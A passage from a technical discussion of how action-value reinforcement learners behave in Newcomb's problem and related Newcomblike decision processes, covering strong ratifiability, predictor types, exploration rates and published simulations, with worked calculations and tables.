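The errors in the last column are only a rough guide, since they are calculated as if the learner never explores or switches. They still suggest that the transition from no repair to repair is gradual, and that a discount factor of zero would have made it sharper. The learner doesn't need to count future rewards here because the current choice doesn't affect later trials.

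The averaging learner avoids this difficulty because its errors shrink as it collects more payoffs. By the end of a run, exploration has given it about 500 payoffs from the action it ranks lower. At p = 0.75, the average of those payoffs has a standard deviation of about 39. The true difference in average payoff between the actions is the same size at roughly p = 0.76. The smaller errors would explain why this learner came closer to the expected-utility calculation.

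The random choice near the threshold may also look different in a single run. If the repair rate averages one half over 50 runs, each learner could be switching often between repairing and staying idle, or half of the learners could be repairing steadily while the other half stay idle.

### An ordinary bandit problem

Meyer and colleagues' result follows from the way they set up the problem, although they present it as an empirical finding. Bell and colleagues noted that with any fixed-accuracy predictor, the reward for each action depends only on the accuracy and chance. The robot therefore faces an ordinary two-armed bandit, which is like a choice between two slot machines whose odds never change. Meyer and colleagues also describe the problem as a bandit.

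A learner that keeps trying both actions against any predictor of fixed accuracy will find out which action has the higher average reward. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows more generally that an agent that repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. He calls the result trivial to prove.

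The learner has to keep trying both actions. Suppose an averaging learner never explores, and the opaque box is empty the first time the learner one-boxes, which happens one time in ten at c = 0.9. Its estimate for one-boxing is then 0. Two-boxing always yields at least 5, so once the learner has tried two-boxing, it will never one-box again.

Standard conditions rule out such failures. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) explains in an appendix on Q-learning that the convergence guarantee requires the learner to explore every action infinitely often, become greedy in the limit, and use suitable learning rates. Usually, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do with a rate of 1/n. Under these conditions, a learner that faces a fixed-accuracy predictor converges to always one-boxing if c is above 0.75 and to always two-boxing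 if c is below 0.75. The guarantee does not apply to the SARSA learner here, because its learning rate and exploration are constant, but the learner can still prefer the better action most of the time, as it did at the extremes of p.

Earlier writers had questioned the assumption of constant accuracy. Weber (2016) notes that Brams, in a 1975 comparison of Newcomb's problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, also took the accuracy as given. Weber cites a 1988 objection that the accuracy may depend on the agent, who cannot rule out in advance that he could prove the prediction wrong. In a simulation with a fixed accuracy, the agent cannot do this, because no strategy changes the probability of a match.

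### What p measures

Meyer and colleagues call p a cooperation probability and define it as the likelihood that the other robot will make the repair, but their formulas do not fit this definition. The payoff of −1,000 occurs when the robot stays idle and the other makes the repair, yet the formula weights it by 1 − p. In the formulas, p is the probability that the other robot does the same as the first, which is the accuracy c of a fixed-accuracy predictor.

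The two meanings lead to opposite recommendations. Let q be the probability that the other party makes the repair, whatever the robot does. Then

- repair: −2,000q − 4,000(1 − q) = −4,000 + 2,000q;
- no repair: −1,000q − 3,000(1 − q) = −3,000 + 2,000q.

Staying idle is now better by 1,000 for every q, even when the partner makes the repair 99 times in 100. A learner would discover this as easily as it discovers the 0.75 threshold in the other case. The SARSA learner in the Newcomb simulation did learn to make the repair at high values of p, so the program must have used p as the probability of a match.

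The same paper also reports a simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with different results. When each robot received only its own payoff, skipping the repair was always better, and the learners learned to skip it. When both received the sum of the two payoffs, they learned to make the repair. The first result is expected if the robots choose independently, and it contradicts Meyer and colleagues' formula for this game, under which the robots should make the repair once p exceeds 0.75. The second result follows from the summed payoffs, which are −4,000 if both robots make the repair, −5,000 if one does and −6,000 if neither does, so each repair adds 1,000 whatever the other robot does.

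The individual version of the dilemma therefore works as a control for the Newcomb simulation. The robot's four payoffs are the same in both, but the other party's act depends on the robot's only in the Newcomb version. That difference explains why the learners made the repair in one version and stayed idle in the other.

The story of the human in the submarine fits the formulas less well. Meyer and colleagues reverse Nozick's problem by having the robot forecast what the human will do. With a good forecast, the robot would know whether it is choosing between −2,000 and −1,000 or between −4,000 and −3,000, and staying idle is better in both cases. The two would match with probability p for either act only if the human anticipated the robot or both responded to something in common, such as the same signs of how serious the leaks are.

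### A predictor that copies the last choice

Suppose the predictor copies the agent's previous choice. If the agent can see that choice, it knows whether the box is full, and the problem has two states. One-boxing always leads to the full state and two-boxing to the empty state. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so Q-learning converges to the optimal policy under the same conditions as before.

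The value of a state is the highest total discounted reward the agent can obtain from it. Each action yields 10 more reward in the full state than in the empty one and leads to the same next state from either, so the full state's value is 10 higher. The earlier condition for one-boxing, a discount factor above 0.5, therefore applies in both states.

With γ = 0.9, the action values are as follows.

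| Last choice | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box (opaque box full) | 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 | 15 + 0.9 × 90 = 96 |
| Two boxes (opaque box empty) | 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 5 + 0.9 × 90 = 86 |

Occasional exploration is enough for the learner to discover this, because even one trial of one-boxing raises its discounted total. An agent that always takes both boxes earns 5 per trial, for a discounted total of 50. If it takes one box once and then goes back to taking both, it receives 0 now, 15 on the next trial and 5 on every trial after that, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 15 + 0.81 × 50 = 54.

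When the predictor is less reliable, the agent needs a higher discount factor γ for one-boxing to be worthwhile. If the predictor predicts the agent's last choice with probability c and the opposite choice otherwise, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box on the next trial by 2c − 1. The agent should then one-box when 10γ(2c − 1) > 5. At c = 0.9, this means γ must exceed 0.625. At c = 0.75, γ would have to exceed 1, so no agent that discounts future rewards should one-box. As γ approaches 1, the threshold for c approaches 0.75, which is also the threshold against a fixed-accuracy predictor.

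Delay has a similar effect. If the predictor copies the agent's choice from d trials ago, one-boxing brings its reward of 10 only after d trials, and the condition for one-boxing becomes 10γ^d > 5. An agent with γ = 0.9 should one-box for delays of up to six trials and take both boxes for longer delays.

Experimental evidence on this case long predates the underwater robots. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, as this predictor copies the agent's. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had several kinds of Q-learners play against Tit-for-Tat, and all of them learned to play optimally. The learners differed in how many past moves they received, how long they explored, and whether they stored their values in a table or a recurrent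 neural network, which can retain information from earlier moves.

Two learners playing each other had more difficulty, because each kept changing the other's environment. Learners that had longer histories, used tables and explored for longer did best. Tit-for-Tat and a predictor that copies the learner's last choice both follow a fixed rule.

### Repeated play and the last trial

Repetition gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box against this predictor. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) follows Lewis in treating Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma. He concludes that one should take both boxes if the problem occurs once, but only one if it repeats indefinitely. He uses this difference to explain why both answers seem plausible, since he thinks Nozick's description could fit either case. He also argues that the predictor's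 success needs no supernatural explanation, because two players who maximize their payoffs in a symmetric game will behave alike.

That explanation requires a predictor with something to gain, and Nozick's being has nothing to gain. Indefinite repetition also does not by itself make cooperation the right choice, because permanent defection by both players is another equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. One-boxing earns more than two-boxing in the running example because the predictor's rule rewards it, and it would earn less if the predictor left the box empty on every trial.

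The calculation above also applies when the number of trials is indefinite. If another trial follows each one with probability γ, an agent that does not discount its rewards has the same expected total reward as one that discounts them by γ in an endless series. It should therefore one-box if γ is greater than one half.

A known end seems to undermine this. If the agent knows that there are exactly 100 trials, it should take both boxes on the last one, because no later box depends on its choice. In a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two reasoning players, each knows that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. By analogy, an agent that foresees the last trial might never one-box.

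Against a predictor that merely copies, however, the argument affects only the last trial. If the agent one-boxes on trial 99, the box on trial 100 will be full, even though the agent is about to take both. One-boxing on trial 99 still costs 5 and brings in 10. Without discounting, the best totals for the last three trials are:

| Trials left | Box full: one-boxing / two-boxing | Box empty: one-boxing / two-boxing |
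|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 15 | 0 / 5 |
| 2 | 25 / 20 | 15 / 10 |
| 3 | 35 / 30 | 25 / 20 |

The backward reasoning works only if the predictor can also foresee the end. Such a predictor would leave the box empty on trial 100 because it expects the agent to take both boxes there. One-boxing on trial 99 could then not fill the box on trial 100, so an agent that considers only the effects of its choices would take both boxes on trial 99 too. The predictor would foresee this, and the same reasoning would repeat back to the first trial. The agent would earn 500 over the 100 trials, while one that the predictor could rely on to one-box every time would earn 1,000.

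A learner can treat the last trial differently only if it can recognise that trial. If its state contains only its last choice, it can't distinguish trial 100 from the others, and it loses 5 by one-boxing there. If its state also includes the number of trials left and it plays the whole series many times, it can learn to one-box 99 times and take both boxes on the last trial.

### A learner that cannot see its last choice

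The result also depends on the learner's memory of its last choice. The SARSA learner in the undersea simulation had only one state, which was enough because the current choice had no effect on later payoffs. A learner facing a predictor that copies its last choice needs more than one state, because each choice affects the next payoff.

Suppose such a learner one-boxes with a fixed probability x, independently on each trial. The box is then full with probability x whichever action the learner takes now, because its current choice is independent of its last one. One-boxing yields 10x on average and two-boxing yields 10x + 5. The extra 10 from a one-boxing choice arrives on the next trial, and the learner credits it to whichever action it takes then.

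A discount factor of 0.9 does not help SARSA learn to one-box. The term γQ(a′) in its update is meant to represent the value of what comes next, but with only one state, the term is the same on average whether the next box is full or empty. SARSA therefore values two-boxing 5 higher than one-boxing at every γ, although always one-boxing would earn more. With x held fixed, each action earns the same average reward as it would against a policy-reading predictor that fills the box with probability x.

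## Running action-value learners against a predictor that reads the policy

If the predictor copies the learner's last choice, the learner can overcome the bias of 5 towards two-boxing by remembering that choice. Against a policy-reading predictor, the same gap of 5 comes from the rules of the problem, so the learner can't remove it by remembering more. Bell and colleagues worked out what action-value learners can converge to against such a predictor.

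### Newcomblike decision processes

A Newcomblike decision process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. T and R can depend on the agent's whole policy π as well as on the state and the action:

- T(s, a, π) gives the probabilities of the next state s′ after action a in state s;
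- R(s, a, s′, π) gives the probabilities of the reward, which must stay within fixed bounds.

A Markov decision process is the special case in which T and R do not depend on π. Since π specifies the agent's behavior in every state, what the agent would do in one state can change its rewards in another. R is also defined for actions that the policy never takes. For example, an agent that always one-boxes faces a full box and would receive 15 if it took both boxes just once.

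The definition does not require the predictor to have goals. Bell and colleagues give this as the main difference from game theory, where the other players respond in their own best interest. They doubt that people respond to AI systems so rationally, since most drivers do not reason well about unlikely disasters such as car crashes. In their other example, users know roughly how a recommendation system works, and a user may avoid a cat video they would like to watch because they expect the system to fill their recommendations with cats.

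Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state and a discount factor of zero. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, the agent's probability of one-boxing.

| Action | Box full (probability x) | Box empty (probability 1 − x) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 | 10x |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 | 10x + 5 |

The action value of two-boxing is higher by 5 for every probability x of one-boxing, but the policy earns 5 + 5x, which is highest at x = 1. If the agent raises x by 0.1, it gives up the transparent box on one more trial in ten and loses an average of 0.5 per trial. The opaque box is also full on one more trial in ten, which adds an average of 1 per trial. The difference between the two action values reflects only the loss, because filling the opaque box more often raises both values equally.

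### A softmax learner that cools slowly

Suppose a softmax learner starts with equal estimates for the two actions, so x = 0.5. The box is full half the time, so one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10. As the estimates approach these values, the learner two-boxes more often. The box is then full less often, and both averages fall by the same amount, so the gap stays at 5.

If the temperature τ falls slowly enough for the estimates to keep up with the policy, x stays close to 1 / (1 + exp(5/τ)). The learner then passes through the following stages.

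| Temperature τ | x | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.488 | 4.88 | 9.88 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 0.378 | 3.78 | 8.78 | 6.89 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 2.69 | 7.69 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.76 | 5.76 | 5.38 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 5.03 |

In the limit, the learner always two-boxes and earns 5 per trial, when it could have earned 10. Its average reward falls throughout, but an action-value learner compares the two actions with each other, not its present average with its past one, and two-boxing yields 5 more at every stage.

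The calculation assumes that the temperature falls slowly. At a temperature of 1, the learner one-boxes only about once in 150 trials, so its estimate for one-boxing changes very slowly. If the temperature had fallen quickly, that estimate could still reflect earlier trials, when the box was often full, and might be higher than the current payoff from two-boxing.

An imperfect policy reader can produce the same gap. The probability that it fills the box depends on x and its accuracy c, but not on the action drawn, so two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing for any c. At c = 0.9, a slowly cooling learner ends up two-boxing and earning 6, while always one-boxing would earn 9. At c = 0.6, the learner also ends up two-boxing, which is the best policy at that accuracy.

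### Strong ratifiability

To describe where such learners can end up, Bell and colleagues use a property they call strong ratifiability. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s when the agent otherwise follows π and the environment responds to π. The policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state s,

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) is the highest of all the action values in s.

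A policy is strongly ratifiable if the agent would not gain by taking any other action while the predictor's response to the policy stays fixed. In the running example, every policy with x above 0 fails this test, because it sometimes one-boxes and one-boxing yields 5 less than two-boxing. At x = 0 the box is always empty, so two-boxing yields 5 and one-boxing yields nothing. This policy is therefore the only strongly ratifiable one, and it has the lowest average reward.

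In other problems a ratifiable policy can be the best one. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to stay with probability one half, which is also optimal. Bell and colleagues also describe a coordination game in which the agent's opponent draws its action from the same policy as the agent. If both choose a, the agent receives 2, if both choose b it receives 1, and otherwise it receives nothing. This game has three strongly ratifiable policies:

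- always a, which earns 2 and is optimal;
- always b, which earns 1;
- a with probability 1/3, which earns 2/3, less than any other policy.

The term comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory on which, roughly, a decision is rational only if, once the agent has made it, no other act has a higher expected utility than the acts it leads to. Philosophers need to explain how a decision differs from the act it selects, and they often do so in terms of causation. Reinforcement learning already separates the two, since the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability, and in Newcomb's problem the requirement can lead to a lower payoff.

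### Why the learner cannot converge to one-boxing

Theorem 2 in Bell and colleagues' paper has two conditions:

1. The learner is greedy in the limit. For any margin δ above zero, the probability that it takes an action whose estimate is at least δ below the highest one approaches zero.
2. Its estimates are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to some policy π∞, its estimates converge to the true action values under π∞.

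If a learner meets both conditions and its policy converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often.

Suppose the learner's probability of one-boxing converged to 0.8. By the second condition, its estimates would converge to 8 for one-boxing and 13 for two-boxing, so from some trial onwards the estimate for two-boxing would always be at least 4 higher. By the first condition, the probability of one-boxing would then approach zero, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument excludes every limit above 0, including 1, where the estimates would converge to 10 and 15. The general proof replaces the gap of 5 with any positive gap between an action's true value and the highest one.

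The second condition is harder to meet. A learner whose x approaches 1 must still two-box infinitely often, or it may never find out that two-boxing yields 15. Bell and colleagues show that tabular Q-learning and SARSA have accurate estimates in the limit if they try every action in every state infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face a process in which T and R vary continuously with the policy. This continuity means that as the policy converges, the environment approaches an ordinary Markov decision process, in which these algorithms are known to find the right values. The theorem also covers learners that replace the table with a neural network, as long as the network's estimates converge to the right values.

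Learners that violate one of these conditions can end up with a different policy. A softmax learner with a constant temperature of 5 does not become greedy in the limit. If its estimates are accurate, it settles at x = 0.27, which is not ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring may keep one-boxing because it never corrects a low estimate of two-boxing's value.

The theorem does not show that the learner converges. In Death in Damascus, an epsilon-greedy learner that meets both conditions cannot converge to any policy, since it never mixes the two actions equally. In Newcomb's problem, the theorem does not rule out a learner whose policy keeps changing forever, or even one that does so while one-boxing on most trials. The cooling calculation suggests that a softmax learner reaches x = 0 if it cools slowly. Bell and colleagues also report that softmax learners converge in many Newcomblike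 problems when the temperature falls slowly enough. But the experiments they present use other problems, including a variant of Death in Damascus, so their case about Newcomb's problem is purely theoretical.

### Why a ratifiable policy always exists

If a problem had no strongly ratifiable policy, Theorem 2 would mean that no learner meeting its conditions could converge there at all. Theorem 3 shows that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one. The proof treats the environment's response to a policy as something one can freeze:

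1. Take any policy π and freeze the environment's response to it. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy.
2. Let φ(π) be the set of all policies that are optimal in this frozen process.
3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about functions whose values are sets, guarantees a policy π that belongs to its own set φ(π). It requires each set to be non-empty and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member). It also requires that, if a sequence of policies and a matching sequence of members of their sets both converge, the second limit belongs to the set of the first. Continuity of the process ensures this last requirement.
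4. Such a policy is optimal given the environment's response to that same policy, so it is strongly ratifiable.

In Newcomb's problem, freezing the predictor's response fixes the probability that the box is full. Two-boxing is better whatever that probability is, so φ(π) always contains only x = 0, which is the fixed point. In Death in Damascus, the best response to a policy that usually stays is to flee, and vice versa. If the agent stays exactly half the time, every policy is an equally good response, so staying half the time is a best response to itself and therefore a fixed point.

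Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if they are equally likely. If the agent's probability of staying in Damascus is at least one half, Death goes to Damascus, and fleeing to Aleppo is better. If the probability is lower, Death goes to Aleppo, and staying is better. No policy takes only the actions that are best given that policy, so a learner that meets the conditions of Theorem 2 can never settle on a policy.

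### Why the Bellman equation fails

Q-learning is based on the Bellman optimality equation. In a Markov decision process, a state's value under the best policy equals the highest value of any action there, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. With one state and γ = 0, the equation sets the best policy's average reward equal to its highest action value.

Bell and colleagues point out that the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem violates this equation. Always one-boxing earns 10, but its highest action value is 15, for two-boxing against a full box. A policy that one-boxes with probability x earns 5 + 5x, and its highest action value is 10x + 5. These are equal only at x = 0, so only the worst policy, always two-boxing, satisfies the equation.

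In a Markov decision process, if an action has a higher value than the agent's current policy, the agent can improve the policy by switching to that action permanently. This no longer works against a predictor that reads the policy. Two-boxing once, with the policy unchanged, raises the reward from 10 to 15, but a policy of two-boxing earns 5 because the predictor responds to the new policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a 2026 workshop paper, cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning action values.

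### The same payoffs as in the 2016 simulation

The robots in Meyer and colleagues' simulation learned to make the repair, which corresponds to one-boxing, when the other party's act matched theirs often enough. Their payoffs are those of the running example on a different scale. If u is a payoff in the running example, the robot's payoff is

r = 200u − 4,000.

This change of scale makes no difference to an action-value learner with γ = 0, provided its starting estimates are rescaled in the same way. Every estimate Q becomes 200Q − 4,000, and this relation holds after each update, so the estimates stay in the same order. Given the same random numbers, an epsilon-greedy learner makes the same choices on both scales, and so does a softmax learner if its temperature is multiplied by 200.

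The stakes therefore cannot explain why the 2016 and 2021 results differ. The two setups use different predictors. The table gives the robot's average payoffs at an accuracy of 0.9, where x is the probability that the robot makes the repair.

| Predictor (c = 0.9) | Repair | No repair | Only strongly ratifiable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-accuracy | −2,200 | −2,800 | Always repair |
| Policy-reading | −3,800 + 1,600x | −2,800 + 1,600x | Never repair |

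A robot that always makes the repair earns −2,200 against both predictors, and one that never does earns −2,800 against both. The predictors differ when the robot departs from its usual policy. If a robot that always repairs stays idle once, it receives an average of −2,800 against the fixed-accuracy predictor but −1,200 against the policy reader. Exploration therefore supports repairing against the fixed-accuracy predictor, but makes idleness look better against the policy reader even though always repairing earns more.

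Theorem 2 applies to both predictors, since a Markov decision process is also a Newcomblike decision process. Against the fixed-accuracy predictor, it allows convergence only to making the repair, the action Meyer and colleagues' learners came to prefer. The two papers are therefore consistent about how action-value learners behave, and their results differ because they use different versions of Newcomb's problem.

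### A predictor that runs a copy of the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a Newcomb simulation that at first looks like a counterexample to Bell and colleagues' theorem. Their environment keeps a copy of the agent. Before each trial, the environment runs the copy and puts 1,000,000 in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. After the trial, it trains the copy on the agent's action and reward, so the two always have the same experience. Alexander and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning agents quickly learn to take only the opaque box, but they do not name the algorithms or give scores for this test.

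Whether the theorem rules this out depends on how the copy gets its random numbers. If the copy draws its own, it one-boxes with probability x independently of the agent's choice, and the environment is a policy reader. But Alexander and colleagues recommend their method for agents that are "semi-deterministic", meaning that identically trained copies act identically within one run of the program. Agents can achieve this by reading their random numbers from a shared list. The copy's choice then always matches the agent's, so the environment is a fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 1. One-boxing always yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000, so any learner that tries both should come to prefer one-boxing.

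There are also cases in between. Suppose that the copy uses the agent's random numbers on a share k of trials and fresh ones on the rest. In the running example, the box is then full with probability

- k + (1 − k)x when the agent one-boxes;
- (1 − k)x when it two-boxes.

The difference is k, so one-boxing pays 10k − 5 more than two-boxing on average. An action-value learner therefore finds one-boxing better when the copy shares the agent's draws on more than half the trials, and two-boxing better when it shares fewer. But a policy that one-boxes with probability x earns an average of 5 + 5x whatever k is, so always one-boxing is the best policy.

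With Nozick's prizes, one-boxing pays 1,000,000k − 1,000 more than two-boxing, so it is better when the copy shares its draws on more than one trial in a thousand. With no sharing, two-boxing pays 1,000 more, but this might not be apparent in a short run because the contents of the box have a standard deviation of 500,000 when x is one half. If x stayed at one half, a learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 would have a typical error of about 115,000 in each estimate. An experimenter testing Theorem 2 should therefore use prizes of similar size, as in the running example, and check that the copy's draws are independent of the agent's.

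### The Tempting Button

Another of Alexander and colleagues' environments tests the theorem's prediction more clearly, and they do report scores for it. In the Tempting Button, an agent moves through a series of rooms, each with a 25 per cent chance of having a button. If there is a button, the agent receives 1 for pushing it and −1 for not. If there isn't, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead runs a copy of the agent to determine what it would do if there were a button, and gives the agent −1 if the copy would push it and 1 if not.

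Let b be the probability that the agent pushes a button when it sees one. Its average reward is

0.25(2b − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2b) = 0.5 − b.

The best policy is never to push, which earns a reward of 0.5 per room. But whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it gives 2 more reward than not pushing and doesn't affect later rooms. Always pushing is therefore the only strongly ratifiable behaviour in rooms with buttons, and it earns −0.5.

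Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps each and averaged the results over five random seeds. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, so Theorem 2 does not cover them. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Algorithm | Average reward per room | Implied probability of pushing |
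|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.95 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.97 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 1.00 |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.74 |

All four scored well below 0, which an agent would earn by pushing half the time, and far below the optimum of 0.5. The two action-value learners scored close to −0.5, which the ratifiable policy earns.

The later journal version, *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues), keeps the Tempting Button but leaves out the Newcomb simulation. It calls environments of this kind extended environments and describes them as a generalisation of Newcomblike decision processes. Alexander and Pedersen (2022) explain in *Pseudo-visibility* that a Newcomblike decision process can query the agent's current policy, while an extended environment can also query how the agent would act after training it has never received.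 The Tempting Button only needs to query what the current policy would do in a room with a button, so it fits Bell and colleagues' definition of a Newcomblike decision process.

Sharing random numbers does not help the learner here, even if the copy predicts perfectly what the agent would do with a button. In Newcomb's problem, the copy and the agent face the same choice, so sharing random numbers makes full boxes more common on the trials when the agent one-boxes, and its action values reflect this. In a room without a button, the copy predicts a choice that the agent does not face. The agent's actions there do not affect its reward, and its estimate for pushing the button leaves out the losses that its tendency to push causes in other rooms.

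## Setting exploration and learning rates

Theorem 2 allows for a learner whose policy never settles. In Newcomb's problem, an epsilon-greedy learner can keep switching policies while one-boxing on most trials and earning far more than the ratifiable policy would. Whether it does depends on its exploration rate, learning rate and initial estimates.

### A learner that keeps switching

Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0 plays the running example against a predictor that fills the opaque box with probability x. The greedy action is the one with the higher estimated value. While one-boxing is greedy, x is 0.9, so one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 14. While two-boxing is greedy, x is 0.1, so one-boxing pays 1 on average and two-boxing pays 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each action always pays exactly its average.

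The table starts from estimates of 9 for one-boxing and 8.9 for two-boxing, and the learner happens to explore on the first trial.

| Trial | Greedy action | Action taken | Reward | Q(one-boxing) | Q(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | One-boxing | Two-boxing | 14 | 9 | 9.41 |
| 2 | Two-boxing | Two-boxing | 6 | 9 | 9.07 |
| 3 | Two-boxing | Two-boxing | 6 | 9 | 8.76 |
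| 4 | One-boxing | One-boxing | 9 | 9 | 8.76 |

One lucky exploratory trial makes two-boxing the greedy action. The predictor responds to the new policy, so two-boxing yields only 6, and after two such trials one-boxing is greedy again. The estimate for one-boxing stays at 9 throughout because the learner does not one-box on trials 2 and 3, when one-boxing would have yielded only 1.

To find the long-run averages, let f be the share of trials on which one-boxing is greedy, and suppose that both estimates hover around the same value q. The upward and downward changes in each estimate must then cancel out:

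- one-boxing: 0.9f(9 − q) = 0.1(1 − f)(q − 1);
- two-boxing: 0.1f(14 − q) = 0.9(1 − f)(q − 6).

The stable solution is q = 8.82 and f = 0.83. One-boxing is therefore the greedy action about five-sixths of the time, and the learner one-boxes on 76 per cent of all trials once exploration is included. Its average reward is 0.83 × 9.5 + 0.17 × 5.5, or about 8.8. These figures were calculated from average rewards, not simulated.

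The estimates are equal in the long run, even though two-boxing pays 5 more under either policy, because the learner does most of its one-boxing while the box is usually full. About 35 per cent of its two-boxing trials are exploratory and pay 14, and the rest pay 6, so two-boxing also averages 8.8. Overall, the box is full on 88 per cent of the one-boxing trials but only 38 per cent of the two-boxing trials. Neal got a similar correlation between choice and prediction by pooling the results of two groups of participants. Here the correlation arises because a single learner changes its policy over time.

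This is consistent with Theorem 2, because the policy keeps jumping between x = 0.9 and x = 0.1 and so never converges. The theorem also requires the learner to be greedy in the limit, and a learner with a constant ε is not.

### How the cycle can end

The learner can get stuck at two-boxing if it explores too often while two-boxing is the greedy choice. Each time it one-boxes then, it receives 1. Five such trials in one stretch of two-boxing lower its estimate for one-boxing from 9 to 8.2, 7.48, 6.83, 6.25 and finally 5.72. The estimate for two-boxing never falls below 6 in this calculation, so the learner can't return to one-boxing.

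A stretch that begins with estimates of 9 and 9.41, as in the table, has about a 1.8 per cent chance of ending this way. A new stretch begins roughly every dozen trials, so if every stretch began with these estimates, the learner would probably be stuck within about a thousand trials. Real rewards of 0, 5, 10 and 15 would add more random variation.

A smaller learning rate makes the cycle much more durable. With α = 0.01, it takes 47 exploratory trials instead of five to bring the estimate for one-boxing from 9 to below 6, while the shares of time in the cycle stay the same. A learner that uses plain averages, with a learning rate of 1/n, approaches the same shares if one-boxing has been greedy on more than about a sixth of its trials so far. Each new payoff then moves its estimates less than the last, so the danger of getting stuck shrinks over time.

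### Published runs of a similar problem

No one seems to have published runs of an epsilon-greedy learner in this version of Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* comes with a code repository called Project-Newcomb, but the paper reports results for Newcomb's problem only for an agent that already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, not for Q-learning or SARSA.

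The closest published work is on pairs of learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two epsilon-greedy Q-learners that each have two dollars and choose whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both invest, each gets 2g, and if neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, the investor gets g and the other player gets 2 + g.

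Keeping the money always pays 2 − g more than investing, and each player gains g if the other invests. The corresponding amounts in the running example are 5 and 10, so the ratios match when g = 4/3.

In the simulations, the learners chose at random with probability 0.1, so each took its non-greedy action with probability 0.05. The learning rate was 0.05 and the discount factor was 0.9. The starting estimates were higher than any return the learners could obtain. The learners settled on mutual defection only when g was low. At higher values they mostly cooperated, with irregular spells of defection. Neither learner could observe earlier moves, so they weren't punishing each other for defecting.

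Banchio and Mantegazza explain the cycle with equations for the average change in each estimate. While both players cooperate, each occasionally tries defection and gets a high reward. Once one of them switches to defection, cooperating becomes much worse for the other, who soon switches too. Mutual defection then gives both a low reward, but their estimates for cooperation are still high because they seldom try it. They return to cooperation at about the same time.

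To solve the equations, they assume that Alice and Bob start with identical estimates, which then stay identical. Each player therefore faces an opponent with the same policy but separate random draws, like the policy reader's copy. This symmetry simplifies the game, since the players' estimates drift apart in actual play and the system can become chaotic. Newcomb's problem doesn't need the assumption, because the predictor reads the learner's own policy.

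### How much exploration the cycle allows

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that under this assumption, the cooperative outcome exists only if the probability of choosing at random is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 4/3 this is 0.293. Half of the random choices pick the greedy action anyway, so the limit on the probability of taking the other action (ε in Newcomb's problem) is 0.146. Above that limit, the learner ends up with two-boxing as its greedy action, whatever estimates it starts with. The table applies their formulas to the running example.

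| ε | One-boxing is greedy | Average reward in the cycle | Average reward if stuck at two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% of trials | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 9.47 | 5.25 |
| 0.10 | 83% | 8.82 | 5.50 |
| 0.14 | 63% | 7.98 | 5.70 |
| 0.15 | No cycle | – | 5.75 |

Besides causing occasional wrong actions, more exploration hurts the learner here by giving it better information about one-boxing while two-boxing is the greedy action. That information discourages the learner from one-boxing.

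The size of the prizes also matters. If the opaque box holds M or nothing and the transparent box holds K, the cycle requires

2ε < 1 − √(K/M).

With Nozick's prizes, K/M is 0.001 and the limit on ε is 0.484, so a learner that chooses almost at random could still have one-boxing as its greedy action much of the time.

### Updating both estimates at once

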